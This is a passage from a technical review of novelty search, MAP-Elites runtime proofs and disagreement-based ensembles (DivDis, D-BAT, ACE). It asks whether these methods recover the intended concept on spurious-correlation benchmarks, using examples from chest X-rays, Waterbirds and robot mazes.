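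They also found that random archives waste more space in higher dimensions. In six dimensions, balls drawn around the archived points filled about 0.5% of the region examined, while balls in the densest regular lattice fill about 37%.

In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020), a simplified novelty search explored an unbounded five-dimensional space. In one example, averaged over 50 runs, it kept adding points to the archive after its coverage had stopped improving. The new points filled in the interior instead of extending the edge. A growing archive is therefore weak evidence of growing coverage. Wiegand measured distances between genomes, so the experiment didn't include the added difficulty of reaching behaviors through genomes. The result also doesn't refute the uniform-sampling claim, since no uniform distribution exists on an unbounded space.

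### What random filling costs

Even if novelty search did sample uniformly, filling every cell would take many more draws than there are cells. When $i$ of $m$ cells are empty, a uniform draw lands in an empty one with probability $i/m$, so the average wait for the next new cell is $m/i$ draws. Adding up the waits gives

$$m\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

Filling all 1,024 cells takes about 7,700 draws on average, including about 710 for the first half of the cells and 1,024 for the last cell alone. With predictions on 30 images instead of ten, filling every cell would take about 23 billion draws.

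Bowman and Grindrod object that an archive-based search should do better than uniform random search because it has a memory. (They describe the 2019 claim as being about parameter space, but it concerns behavior space.) An ideal search that could aim at empty cells would need only 1,024 draws. Novelty search can't aim like this, but it can avoid some repetition. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several related searches by discouraging them from exploring similar genomes, which improved coverage in its experiments.

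Unequal probabilities matter more than repetition. Suppose each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the lung rule's cell, and the other 1,023 cells are equally likely. Filling the lung rule's cell then takes a million draws on average, and a 95% chance of filling it takes about three million. After 10,000 draws, the search will probably have filled all the other cells, giving an archive coverage of 99.9%, but there is a 99% chance that the lung rule's cell is still empty.

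### Runtime proofs for MAP-Elites

Runtime analysis proves how many candidates a search must evaluate, on average, to reach a stated goal. It usually expresses this number in $O$-notation, where $O(n^2)$ means the number grows no faster than a constant multiple of $n^2$ as the problem size $n$ increases.

*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) distinguishes between covering an archive, which means putting a candidate in every cell, and covering it optimally, which means putting the best possible candidate in every cell. In its main example, a genome is a string of $n$ bits and the descriptor is the number of ones, so there are $n + 1$ cells. At each step, MAP-Elites copies a randomly chosen stored string and flips each bit of the copy with probability about $1/n$.

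Suppose the lowest filled cell holds a string with $i$ ones. The search picks this string with a probability of at least $1/(n+1)$, and it flips exactly one of the ones, and nothing else, with a probability of at least $i/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The result lands in the next cell down, so the average wait is at most $en(n+1)/i$ steps. Adding the waits for every cell, and doubling the sum to allow for the cells above the starting point, gives a limit of

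$$2en(n+1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) = O(n^2 \log n).$$

For $n = 100$, this is about 285,000 candidates. Random sampling would take about $10^{30}$ draws to find the all-ones string. MAP-Elites is much faster because it can mutate the string in a filled cell to reach a neighboring cell.

The bound holds for any quality score, because an empty cell accepts any candidate. Optimal coverage has no such general bound. With 100 bits, the middle cell has about $10^{29}$ possible strings. If one of them scores highest and the scores of the others don't help locate it, finding it takes exponential time.

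Using fewer, wider cells can slow even ordinary coverage. If each cell spans two values of the descriptor instead of one, the bound rises from order $n^2 \log n$ to order $n^3$. When the quality score is also the number of ones, each cell keeps the string with the most ones, so reaching the cell below requires flipping two ones at once. Bossek and Sudholt prove that the search then does take time of order $n^3$.

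They and other researchers have proved results for more useful problems, each with its own descriptor:

| Problem | Descriptor | What the search finds | Expected number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of $n$ bits, any quality score | Number of ones | Some string for every cell | $O(n^2 \log n)$ |
| Cheapest network connecting $n$ points, with $m$ possible links | Number of separate pieces | The cheapest network | $O(n^2 m)$ |
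| Set cover with $n$ sets and $m$ elements | Number of elements covered | A cover costing at most $\ln m + 1$ times the minimum | $O\big(mn(m + \log n + \log \frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\min}})\big)$ |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of $n$ places | Start and destination | The shortest path for every cell | $O(n^2 \Delta \max\{\ell, \log n\})$ |

Bossek and Sudholt proved the network result, which assumes that the costs of the links aren't astronomically large.

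Qian and colleagues proved the set cover result. Suppose a health service wants to open the cheapest group of clinics that together serve all $m$ towns, choosing from $n$ possible clinics that each serve certain towns at a certain cost. MAP-Elites keeps the cheapest group it has found for each number of towns served. It can follow the greedy method, which adds one clinic at a time, because each partial group has its own cell. For 100 towns, the guarantee is a cost of at most 5.6 times the minimum. In the table, $w_{\max}/w_{\min}$ is the cost of the most expensive clinic divided by the cost of the least expensive.

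Qian and colleagues also prove that on some problems, an evolutionary search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates takes exponential time on average to find a good solution. In their proof for a related problem, where the goal is to cover as much as possible with a limited number of sets, the average is high because an extremely unlikely start traps the search for long enough to outweigh its rarity. The proof therefore doesn't show that a typical run fails.

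Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms with Quality Diversity* that most earlier proofs are about finding a single best solution, with the archive only a means to that end. For shortest paths, they prove optimal coverage. In the table, $\Delta$ is the largest number of roads meeting at one place, and $\ell$ is the largest number of roads in any shortest path. The proof works because any stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so a mutation that adds one road to the best route from A to B can produce the best route from A to C. Joining two stored routes end to end can speed this up, and if the search only tries pairs that meet, $O(n^3 \log n)$ candidates are enough on any road network.

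All of these proofs depend on the descriptor. For example, if a bit string's quality depends only on its number of ones, all the strings in a cell are equally good, so filling every cell also finds the best solution for each. Bossek and Sudholt warn that swapping the meanings of zero and one in some bits would invalidate this proof. The other problems in the table have descriptors that lead step by step toward good solutions, and a score that measures exactly what the designers want, whereas the hospital's score can't distinguish the lung rule from the drain rule.

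### When a full archive contains the intended concept

What a full archive can guarantee depends on whether it achieves optimal coverage or only coverage. Each hypothesis that a search can reach belongs to a cell, and a hypothesis is good if its target error is within the tolerance $\tau$.

- Ordinary coverage guarantees containment only if some cell has nothing but good hypotheses. If every cell has at least one bad hypothesis, the archive could consist entirely of bad ones.
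- Optimal coverage guarantees containment only if, in some cell, all the hypotheses with the highest quality score are good. Bad hypotheses in that cell do no harm if they score lower.

For a particular good hypothesis to end up in the archive, three conditions must hold:

1. Mutations can reach it, or another good hypothesis in the same cell.
2. No bad rival takes its place. A higher-scoring rival always would, and an equal-scoring one might.
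3. The budget is large enough for the search to find it.

A descriptor can satisfy the ordinary coverage condition if it is detailed enough. If it lists a classifier's predictions on $n$ target images, and the designers measure error on those same images, every hypothesis in the lung rule's cell classifies them all correctly. A full archive must then contain a hypothesis that matches the intended concept on that sample, but for 100 images it needs about $10^{30}$ cells.

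A cruder descriptor makes the archive easy to fill but loses the guarantee. If the descriptor is the share of the 100 images that a classifier flags as positive, the archive has only 101 cells. If mutations could flip individual predictions, this would be the number-of-ones descriptor, and MAP-Elites would fill the archive after trying at most about 285,000 candidates on average. But the archive would keep only one hypothesis in the cell for 50% positive predictions, which covers about $10^{29}$ different prediction patterns.

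### A full archive without the intended concept

Four target X-rays are enough to show how this can go wrong. Patient A has a small collapsed lung and patient B a large one, and neither has a drain. Patients C and D have healthy lungs, with a narrow drain in C and a wide one in D. The correct predictions are 1100, and the drain rule's are 0011. The two rules give opposite answers for every patient, but both flag 50% of them, so they share a cell. They also have the same quality score, so MAP-Elites keeps whichever it finds first. If that is the drain rule, the finished archive could look like this:

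| Share flagged | Stored rule: flag the image if it shows... | Predictions for A, B, C, D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | a collapsed lung and a drain | 0000 | 50% |
| 25% | a wide drain, or any drain with a collapsed lung | 0001 | 25% |
| 50% | a drain | 0011 | 0% |
| 75% | a drain or a large collapsed lung | 0111 | 25% |
| 100% | a collapsed lung or a drain | 1111 | 50% |

In the training data, every diseased patient has a drain, and no healthy patient has a drain or a collapsed lung. Every rule in the archive is 100% accurate on this data, and archive coverage is 100%, so the QD-score is as high as possible. Yet none of the rules does better than guessing on the target patients. Running the search longer won't help, because no new candidate can score higher than those already stored.

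Accepting ties doesn't solve the problem. Bossek and Sudholt's version of MAP-Elites replaces a stored candidate when a new one scores at least as well, so the lung rule could displace the drain rule, but another drain rule could then replace it. If 99% of the perfect-scoring candidates that land in the cell are drain rules, the cell will hold a drain rule about 99% of the time.

The rules don't have to be exact opposites for this to happen. In the earlier example with ten X-rays, the lung rule flags six patients. So does the version of the drain rule that swaps its answers on images with a scanner mark, although that version is right about only four of the ten. Both rules fit the training labels, so they would compete for the same place.

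MAP-Elites carries out its task correctly even though it loses the lung rule. If quality means training accuracy, its archive of five rules has the best possible candidate in every cell. Liu and colleagues point out that candidates with identical descriptors can perform very differently, and that quality-diversity methods deal with this by also considering quality. That works for robots whose speed the search can measure, but not for two classifiers that differ only on unlabeled images.

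Coverage figures can also depend on how a program assigns candidates to cells. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), a version of MAP-Elites places each sound in every cell that is empty or where it beats the current occupant. The first sound therefore filled the whole archive, and coverage was 100% from then on. When each new sound could win only the cell that suited it best, coverage reached 57.4% on average.

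## Experiments with classifiers and a known intended concept

Researchers use planted-concept tests to measure how often a search on real images returns the rule its designers want, which proofs about filling a behavior space don't establish. Each test uses two known concepts that agree on the training data but disagree on the test data. In these tests, diverse search often recovers concepts that ordinary training misses completely, but its success depends on details that a designer facing a new problem wouldn't know.

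### How the tests work

Some tests use images that join a digit with a car or truck. In the versions that Lee et al. and Pagliardini et al. used, the vehicle determines the right answer, and the digit is random in the test images. A network that uses only the digit gets 100% accuracy in training and 50% in the test.

Other tests remove examples from existing collections. In Waterbirds, the data set of birds pasted onto land or water, most training images have a background that matches the bird. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions and called the result Waterbirds-CC, for "complete correlation". They did the same with pairs of attributes in the CelebA face collection, and with MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so a network can rely on those words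 and ignore the meaning.

For most of these edited datasets, the important score is worst-group accuracy. A rule that uses only the background misclassifies every water bird on land, so it scores 0%, while random guessing scores 50%.

### The first successes

Lee and colleagues gave DivDis two heads and used labels for 16 target examples to choose between them. They compared it with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO was not designed for complete correlations, because it needs some training examples that break the correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy. Guessing would score about 33% on MultiNLI-CC and 50% on the other tests.

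| Intended concept (spurious concept) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Slightly open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences (negation words) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

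DivDis did better in five of the six comparisons, most of them by a wide margin. The exception was wavy hair, where ordinary training already did fairly well. The network may have tended toward the intended concept from the start, in which case training its heads to disagree could only move them away from it.

The bird test also supports the principle that selection can't make up for a missing hypothesis. An ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Adding DivDis's selection step raised this only to 36.0%, because neither network was very good. When the set contains a good hypothesis, selection needs few labels. DivDis with four target labels beat two other methods that used 128.

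Pagliardini and colleagues reported similar successes for D-BAT, again with two hypotheses. The last column shows the results when the unlabeled images came from categories in neither the training nor the test set.

| Intended concept (spurious concept) | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled test images | D-BAT, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a digit (its color) | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
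| Coat or dress (attached digit) | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck (attached digit) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

(The last column of the first row uses only five digits in training and testing, which makes the task easier. Ordinary training scored 27.1% in that setting.) Using unlabeled pictures of frogs and cats lowered D-BAT's score on the car-or-truck task by about 15 points, leaving it not far above guessing. A hospital could see a similar drop if its unlabeled X-rays came from a different kind of patient.

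None of these results would meet a tolerance of 5%. D-BAT comes closest, with an average error of 5.2% on coats and dresses. Some of the error may come from the difficulty of the pictures, since even a network trained directly on the intended concept makes mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the chest X-rays in CXR14, where the correlation between drains and collapsed lungs is incomplete. It raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, while the AUC for patients with one fell from 0.904 to 0.902, so the gap between the two groups remained large. They had also chosen the unlabeled X-rays so that half of them showed a drain, which required knowing that drains were the problem.

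### Twenty heads and four concepts

Most of these tests have two concepts and two hypotheses. Lee and colleagues ran a broader check on the square from the earlier proof, where straight boundaries from horizontal to vertical all fit the training data. They trained 20 heads at once, each restricted to a straight boundary, and together the heads spanned the whole range.

This is real coverage, but of an unusually small class. Only the boundary's angle can vary, over a range of 90 degrees. With 20 evenly spaced boundaries, every possible boundary would be within about 2.4 degrees of one of them, and the nearest would misclassify at most about 2% of the square. A neural network that classifies images can vary in far more ways.

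The four-picture collages are a harder test. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each picture, and the last column gives the upper bound that Lee and colleagues list.

| Concept | DivDis, 2 heads | DivDis, 4 heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Vehicle | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

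With four heads, DivDis closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and the upper bound for house numbers and clothing, but only 18% for vehicles. If the vehicle were the intended concept, the set of heads would be nearly useless, even though there were as many heads as concepts.

Teney and colleagues' 2021 gradient-based method did better on vehicles, scoring 58.4% with 16 separate networks, and did better overall with up to 96 networks. But when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their version of that method found only the digit, while DivDis scored about the same as before. This fits the earlier concern about applying gradient penalties to images with many pixels.

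### Changing the mix rate

To test how much the unlabeled data matter, Benoit and colleagues kept the training set of joined digits and vehicles fixed and varied how often the two concepts disagreed in the unlabeled images (the mix rate). They measured the best hypothesis's accuracy on the same balanced test set. Consistent with their proof for the square, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

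The effect was much smaller on faces, where hair color was the intended concept and gender was the spurious one. The researchers trained DivDis's heads one after another to make the method comparable with D-BAT.

| Mix rate of the unlabeled faces | D-BAT, average accuracy | DivDis in sequence, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

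Each method again did best at the mix rate that suits it, but changing the rate between 100% and 50% changed accuracy by less than two points. A loss of thirty points is therefore closer to the worst case than to the typical one. These accuracies are averages over all faces and could hide larger losses in small groups such as blond men.

Daniels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison that included ACE. They used six data sets with complete correlations: a toy grid, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, faces, and a two-answer version of MultiNLI. They set the mix rate of the target data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran each configuration with three random seeds. Every method trained two heads or networks. The score was the average accuracy on both concepts after matching, minus the score of ordinary training.

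They tried one version of ACE with a lower bound of 10% on the mix rate and another with a bound of 50%. The results depended on how well the bound fitted:

- At a true mix rate of 10%, the version with the 10% bound beat every other method. Its advantage shrank as the true rate rose.
- At true mix rates of 50% and above, the version with the 50% bound was best. Below 50%, where its bound was false, it did poorly.
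- DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, which agrees with the findings of Benoit and colleagues.

Using ACE therefore still requires knowing the mix rate, although the damage from a wrong bound seems to vary. On the three realistic data sets, the version with the 50% bound had roughly the highest worst-group accuracy for the intended concept across the mix rates, including rates below 50%.

The best mix rate for DivDis depends on how common each class is. In the face data, nearly all disagreements are of one kind, so raising the mix rate also changes how common each hair color and gender is. According to the researchers' figures, hair color and gender become independent at a mix rate of about 75%.

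ACE's lead warrants some caution for two reasons. The score gives as much credit for finding the spurious concept as for finding the intended one, but a hospital needs the intended one. Also, two of the researchers work for Aligned AI, a company that partly funded the study, and ACE has a patent pending.

### Pretraining and architecture

The network can matter more than the disagreement loss. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods from ten starting points, two untrained and eight pretrained on ImageNet in different ways. They used Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, which has images of 65 kinds of objects. Its training images are product pictures and clip art, and its test images are ordinary photographs, so it tests a change of style, with no planted spurious concept.

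The table shows six of the ten starting points. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are standard designs for image networks. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways to pretrain a network without labels.

| Starting point | Waterbirds-CC, worst group: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home, average: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untrained | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
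| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

Replacing the best starting point with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and the data set. Only one of the ten starting points gave DivDis a hypothesis with a worst-group accuracy above 50% on the bird data set, and only three did so for D-BAT.

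There was also no pretrained network that was a safe default. ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels was the best choice for both methods on Office-Home, but with DivDis it scored 22.7% on the birds. ImageNet accuracy didn't predict success either. The MAE network was the most accurate of the pretrained networks on ImageNet after further training, but it was never the best choice in these experiments.

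The two data sets lead to different conclusions about how much the pressure to disagree contributes. On the birds, with the best pretraining, D-BAT and DivDis both improved on ordinary training by about 40 points. On Office-Home, D-BAT scored three points above the best ordinary result and DivDis scored five below it, so the choice of pretraining mattered far more there than the choice of method.

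Results vary between laboratories even with the same design and pretraining. Lee and colleagues reported 82.4% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC. The figure was 70.5% for Benoit and colleagues, who used a different version of the data set and turned off the random alterations that DivDis normally makes to its training images.

### Swapping the winner

The best network can also depend on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this in an experiment designed to make the effect as clear as possible. The intended concept was again a division of the CIFAR-10 categories into two groups. They also used two other labelings of the same images, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, tends to learn. The training set contained only images on which all three labelings agreed.

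They made two sets of unlabeled images. In the first, the intended concept always contradicted the fully connected network's favorite and agreed with ResNet-18's favorite half of the time. In the second, the roles were reversed. D-BAT, with two hypotheses, had the following test accuracy:

| The intended concept always contradicts... | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| the fully connected network's favorite | 89.2% | 56.7% |
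| ResNet-18's favorite | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The mix rate is 100% for the network whose preferred concept always disagrees with the intended one, and D-BAT works well at that rate. For the other network, the mix rate is 50%, and D-BAT does little better than guessing. As the researchers gradually changed one unlabeled set into the other, one network's accuracy rose steadily while the other's fell. They saw a similar reversal when they replaced the fully connected network with a vision transformer.

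The mix rate is hard to estimate because it measures disagreement between the intended concept and a particular spurious one, and which spurious concept matters depends on what the network learns first. A hospital could count the patients who have a drain or a collapsed lung but not both, then switch to a network that relies on scanner marks instead, and the count would no longer apply.

The experiment proves that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common. To strengthen the effect, the researchers replaced each preferred labeling outside the training set with the network's own predictions. They tested only D-BAT but expect DivDis to have the same weakness.

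### Adding more hypotheses

Benoit and colleagues tested on Waterbirds-CC whether a larger candidate set can compensate for choosing the wrong network. They used each method's second-best starting point.

| Number of hypotheses | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, best so far | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| D-BAT, newest hypothesis alone | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| DivDis, best head | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

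D-BAT keeps its earlier networks as it adds new ones, so its best score can't fall. The score stayed flat because every later network was worse than the second. DivDis trains a new set of heads for each number of hypotheses, and its changes were well within the variation between runs. On Office-Home, going from two hypotheses to five raised D-BAT's best score by less than a point and lowered DivDis's by almost three.

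On the birds, DivDis's best head became less accurate as the number of heads increased, up to the 64 tested. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training stops minimizing the disagreement term properly beyond about eight heads, because the term is an average over all pairs. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two heads that agree completely barely affect the average. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead, which would make DivDis more like novelty search, where each candidate is compared with its nearest neighbors.

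More heads did help with the four-picture collages, where two heads couldn't represent four concepts. The difference may be that Waterbirds-CC has only two obvious concepts, so a third head's predictions have to differ on some other basis. In either case, extra hypotheses are not independent attempts at the intended concept, so the earlier formula $1 - (1-p)^K$, which assumes independence, would overestimate the chance of finding it.

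### When the training data include exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also ran tests on the original Waterbirds dataset, whose training set includes some birds on the wrong background. In one version, both heads learned from the bird labels, and in the other, the second head learned from background labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy for bird type, with the standard deviation across runs.

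| Method | Bird labels only | Bird and background labels |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, 50% bound | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 75.6% ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 66.9% ± 3.2 |
| ACE, 10% bound | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 54.3% ± 8.8 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 | not tested |
| D-BAT | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 50.3% ± 5.4 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in the first column is smaller than DivDis's variation between runs. But ACE found the background concept much more reliably, with an average accuracy of 90.7% compared with 72.9%. Background labels helped D-BAT most, probably because they gave its first network a clean concept to disagree with.

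D-BAT's average accuracy here was 60.2%, far below the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training. They trained for 300 passes through the data with a disagreement weight of 0.0001, chosen using labeled validation images like those in the test. Daniels and colleagues trained for at most five passes with a weight of 0.15, chosen without any target labels. Either difference could explain much of the gap. A designer without target labels would have to choose the weight without them, as Daniels and colleagues did.

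When exceptions are available, simpler methods can also do better. One, JTT, trains a network, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. In the figures that Lee and colleagues compiled for the original CelebA data, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% and DivDis 55.0% when both were tuned on labels that identified the groups. Without those labels, JTT fell to 40.6% while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

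### What the experimenters knew

These tests need a known answer to measure containment, but that answer can also influence the search. In the D-BAT experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues used validation labels to decide which of the two networks was better. For the joined images, those labels came from data in which the digit was already random. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a good hypothesis exists, but a hospital choosing its settings would have no such labels.

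Lee and colleagues argue that DivDis can be tuned with source labels alone, because accuracy on the source data rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target data across a range of settings on the original Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues object that source accuracy can't be relied on when the spurious and intended concepts are completely correlated in the source data, because the spurious concept then has perfect source accuracy too. In their tests with complete correlations, source loss had almost no relationship with DivDis's test error, and for ACE a lower source loss went with a higher test error.

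The researchers propose adding the loss on unlabeled target data. This combined loss predicted test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but it worked well for DivDis and D-BAT only when the mix rate suited the method. This is probably ACE's most useful advantage for a designer without target labels. But ACE still benefited from knowledge of the data sets. The researchers split its bound evenly between the two kinds of disagreement for the three balanced data sets and pooled the two kinds for the three unbalanced ones. The opposite choice gave clearly worse results.

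Experimenters who know the concepts also know how many heads to train and which unlabeled images to collect. Half of the test images in Waterbirds show a bird on the wrong background, so the heads have plenty of relevant images to disagree on. A hospital's X-rays also differ in brightness, posture and equipment, and a test with two clean concepts gives the heads few chances to disagree about unrelated features like these.

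The networks in these classifier tests were also small by current standards. ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and the language model BERT were among the largest. Better pretraining could make intended concepts easier to find, as it did for the birds. But larger networks can disagree more easily for irrelevant reasons, as D-BAT's need for smaller weights suggested.

Finally, the studies cover few separate problems. They report average accuracy, not how often a set contained the intended concept, but even a perfect record would prove little. If a method had succeeded on all six data sets that Daniels and colleagues used, and those were a random sample of the problems designers face, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The data sets are not a random sample, because researchers chose them knowing which two concepts each one contained.

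## Maze and robot experiments on the choice of behavior descriptor

The classifier tests with a known answer all used ensembles trained to disagree. Researchers have tested novelty search and related quality-diversity methods mostly on simulated robots, in tasks where success is easy to recognize. Several of these experiments change only the behavior descriptor, and their results range from near-certain success to near-certain failure. Even specialists have found it hard to predict which descriptor will work.

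### One maze, many descriptors

Lehman and Stanley's hard maze has dead ends that lead toward the exit. A small neural network steers a robot through the maze, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicate the direction of the exit. A run succeeds if a robot finishes within five units of the exit before the search tries 250,000 networks.

Successful runs of novelty search took about 35,000 networks on average when the descriptor was the robot's final position. The table compares this version with several variations.

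| Search in the hard maze | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Novelty search, final position as descriptor | 39 of 40 |
| Rewarding closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Choosing parents at random | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty search, archive limited to 250 robots | 40 of 40 |
| Novelty search, distance to the exit as descriptor | 11 of 40 |
| Novelty search, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 |
| Rewarding closeness, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 |

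Random selection did about as well as rewarding closeness to the exit, so the fitness score did not help the search in this maze. In an easier maze, rewarding closeness worked in all 40 runs and random selection in only 21, but novelty search was about three times as fast as rewarding closeness.

Without the two outer walls, robots can wander into endless empty space. Every new stopping place there counts as novel, so a robot that drifts away in a slightly different direction scores as high as one that learns to steer around walls. The same descriptor now rewards behavior unrelated to the maze.

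Using distance to the exit as the descriptor causes a different problem, because all robots that stop equally far from the exit look alike. Suppose an archived robot is stuck in a dead end 20 units from the exit. A robot that stops 20 units away on the correct route then earns no credit for being somewhere new. Even so, this version beat the search that rewarded closeness. (The paper gives that search's successes as 3 in one place and 4 in another, but the difference is statistically significant either way.)

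Recording the robot's position less precisely did much less harm. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a square grid and recorded only the cell where each robot stopped. They tried 24 grids, from 2 × 2 cells up to about 17 million cells on a side, with 40 runs each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The slowest grid was 4 × 4, which took about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times the original figure.

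Adding detail to the descriptor did little harm either. The search wasn't significantly slower when they recorded 200 positions along the robot's route, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. They suggest this is because their evolutionary method starts with very small networks and gradually adds connections. Small networks can't produce most of the possible 400-number records, so the search finds simple behavior first and chaotic behavior later.

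A rough descriptor also worked for a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. The descriptor recorded only the position of the robot's center of mass at each second of a 15-second trial, not its balance or leg movements. Novelty search still produced robots that walked significantly farther than those from a search that rewarded distance.

### Which candidates can share a descriptor

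These results suggest that which candidates a descriptor treats as the same matters more than how much information it leaves out. A coarse grid groups robots that stop near one another, while distance to the exit can group robots on opposite sides of the maze. Lehman and Stanley conclude that grouping is harmful when it hides "stepping stones", the intermediate behaviors from which a search can reach the solution, but they don't define the term precisely.

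Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, supply a definition. Their idea is that two genomes can safely share a descriptor if their descendants have the same prospects. To measure this, they take a genome $x$ and mutate it $K$ times in a row. Let $D_K(x, y)$ be the probability that the result is genome $y$. For $K = 0$ it is 1 if $x = y$ and 0 otherwise, and after that

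$$D_K(x, y) = \sum_z D_{K-1}(x, z) \, \Pr(z \to y),$$

where $\Pr(z \to y)$ is the probability that one mutation turns $z$ into $y$. The descendant fitness probability adds this up over all genomes with a given fitness $f$:

$$D^F_K(x, f) = \sum_{y \,:\, F(y) = f} D_K(x, y).$$

For example, imagine a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with the exit in C. Each mutation either leaves a robot's stopping place unchanged or moves it to a neighboring cell, and all the options are equally likely. After one mutation, a robot in B has a one-third chance of being at the exit, while a robot in A has none. After two, the chances are

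$$\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{18} \approx 28\% \quad \text{from B}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 17\% \quad \text{from A}.$$

A descriptor that merged A and B would hide the progress from one to the other.

Two robots with the same current fitness can have different prospects. One in a dead end and one on the correct route may be equally far from the exit, but the second needs fewer lucky mutations to reach it.

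Kistemaker and Whiteson derive two hypotheses. If two genomes have identical prospects, merging them should make the search more efficient, because exploring both would repeat the same work. If their prospects differ, merging can help only when the prospects are similar and the old descriptor placed the genomes far apart.

### Grid worlds

The experiments tested the hypotheses in an artificial world where prospects are easy to work out. A genome is a list of four positions on a 100 × 100 grid, all starting in one corner. The task is to get position 1 to the opposite corner, and the other three positions are irrelevant. Each mutation shifts every coordinate by at most 3. Each version ran 70 times, with a limit of two million evaluations per run.

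| Descriptor | Result |
|---|---|
| Position 1 and three irrelevant positions | 29 of 70 runs failed |
| Position 1 and two irrelevant positions | 21 of 70 runs failed |
| Position 1 alone | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| Position 1, merging mirror images across the start-to-goal diagonal | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| Position 1, merging mirror images across the other diagonal | 64 of 70 runs failed |

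The search could keep finding novel behaviors indefinitely by varying the irrelevant positions, without getting closer to the goal. Removing those positions from the descriptor made the task manageable.

The last two rows both roughly halve the number of possible descriptors, but with opposite effects. Folding the grid along the line from start to goal merges places like (10, 60) and (60, 10), which are equally good to continue from. Folding it along the other diagonal merges the goal with the start, so a candidate that has almost reached the goal gets nearly the same descriptor as one that hasn't moved. The share of patients flagged has the same defect as a descriptor for X-ray classifiers if the lung rule and the drain rule flag the same share.

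Kistemaker and Whiteson also merged neighboring positions into square blocks. This never sped up the search, since neighbors already added little to each other's novelty, and it slowed the search greatly once the blocks were too wide for a mutation to cross. The sharp slowdown came between block widths of 2 and 5 for mutation shifts of up to 3, between 5 and 10 for shifts of up to 6, and between 10 and 20 for shifts of up to 12. Every position in a block has the same descriptor, so the search moves at random until it crosses an edge. The same effect could explain why the coarsest grids slowed the search in the hard maze.

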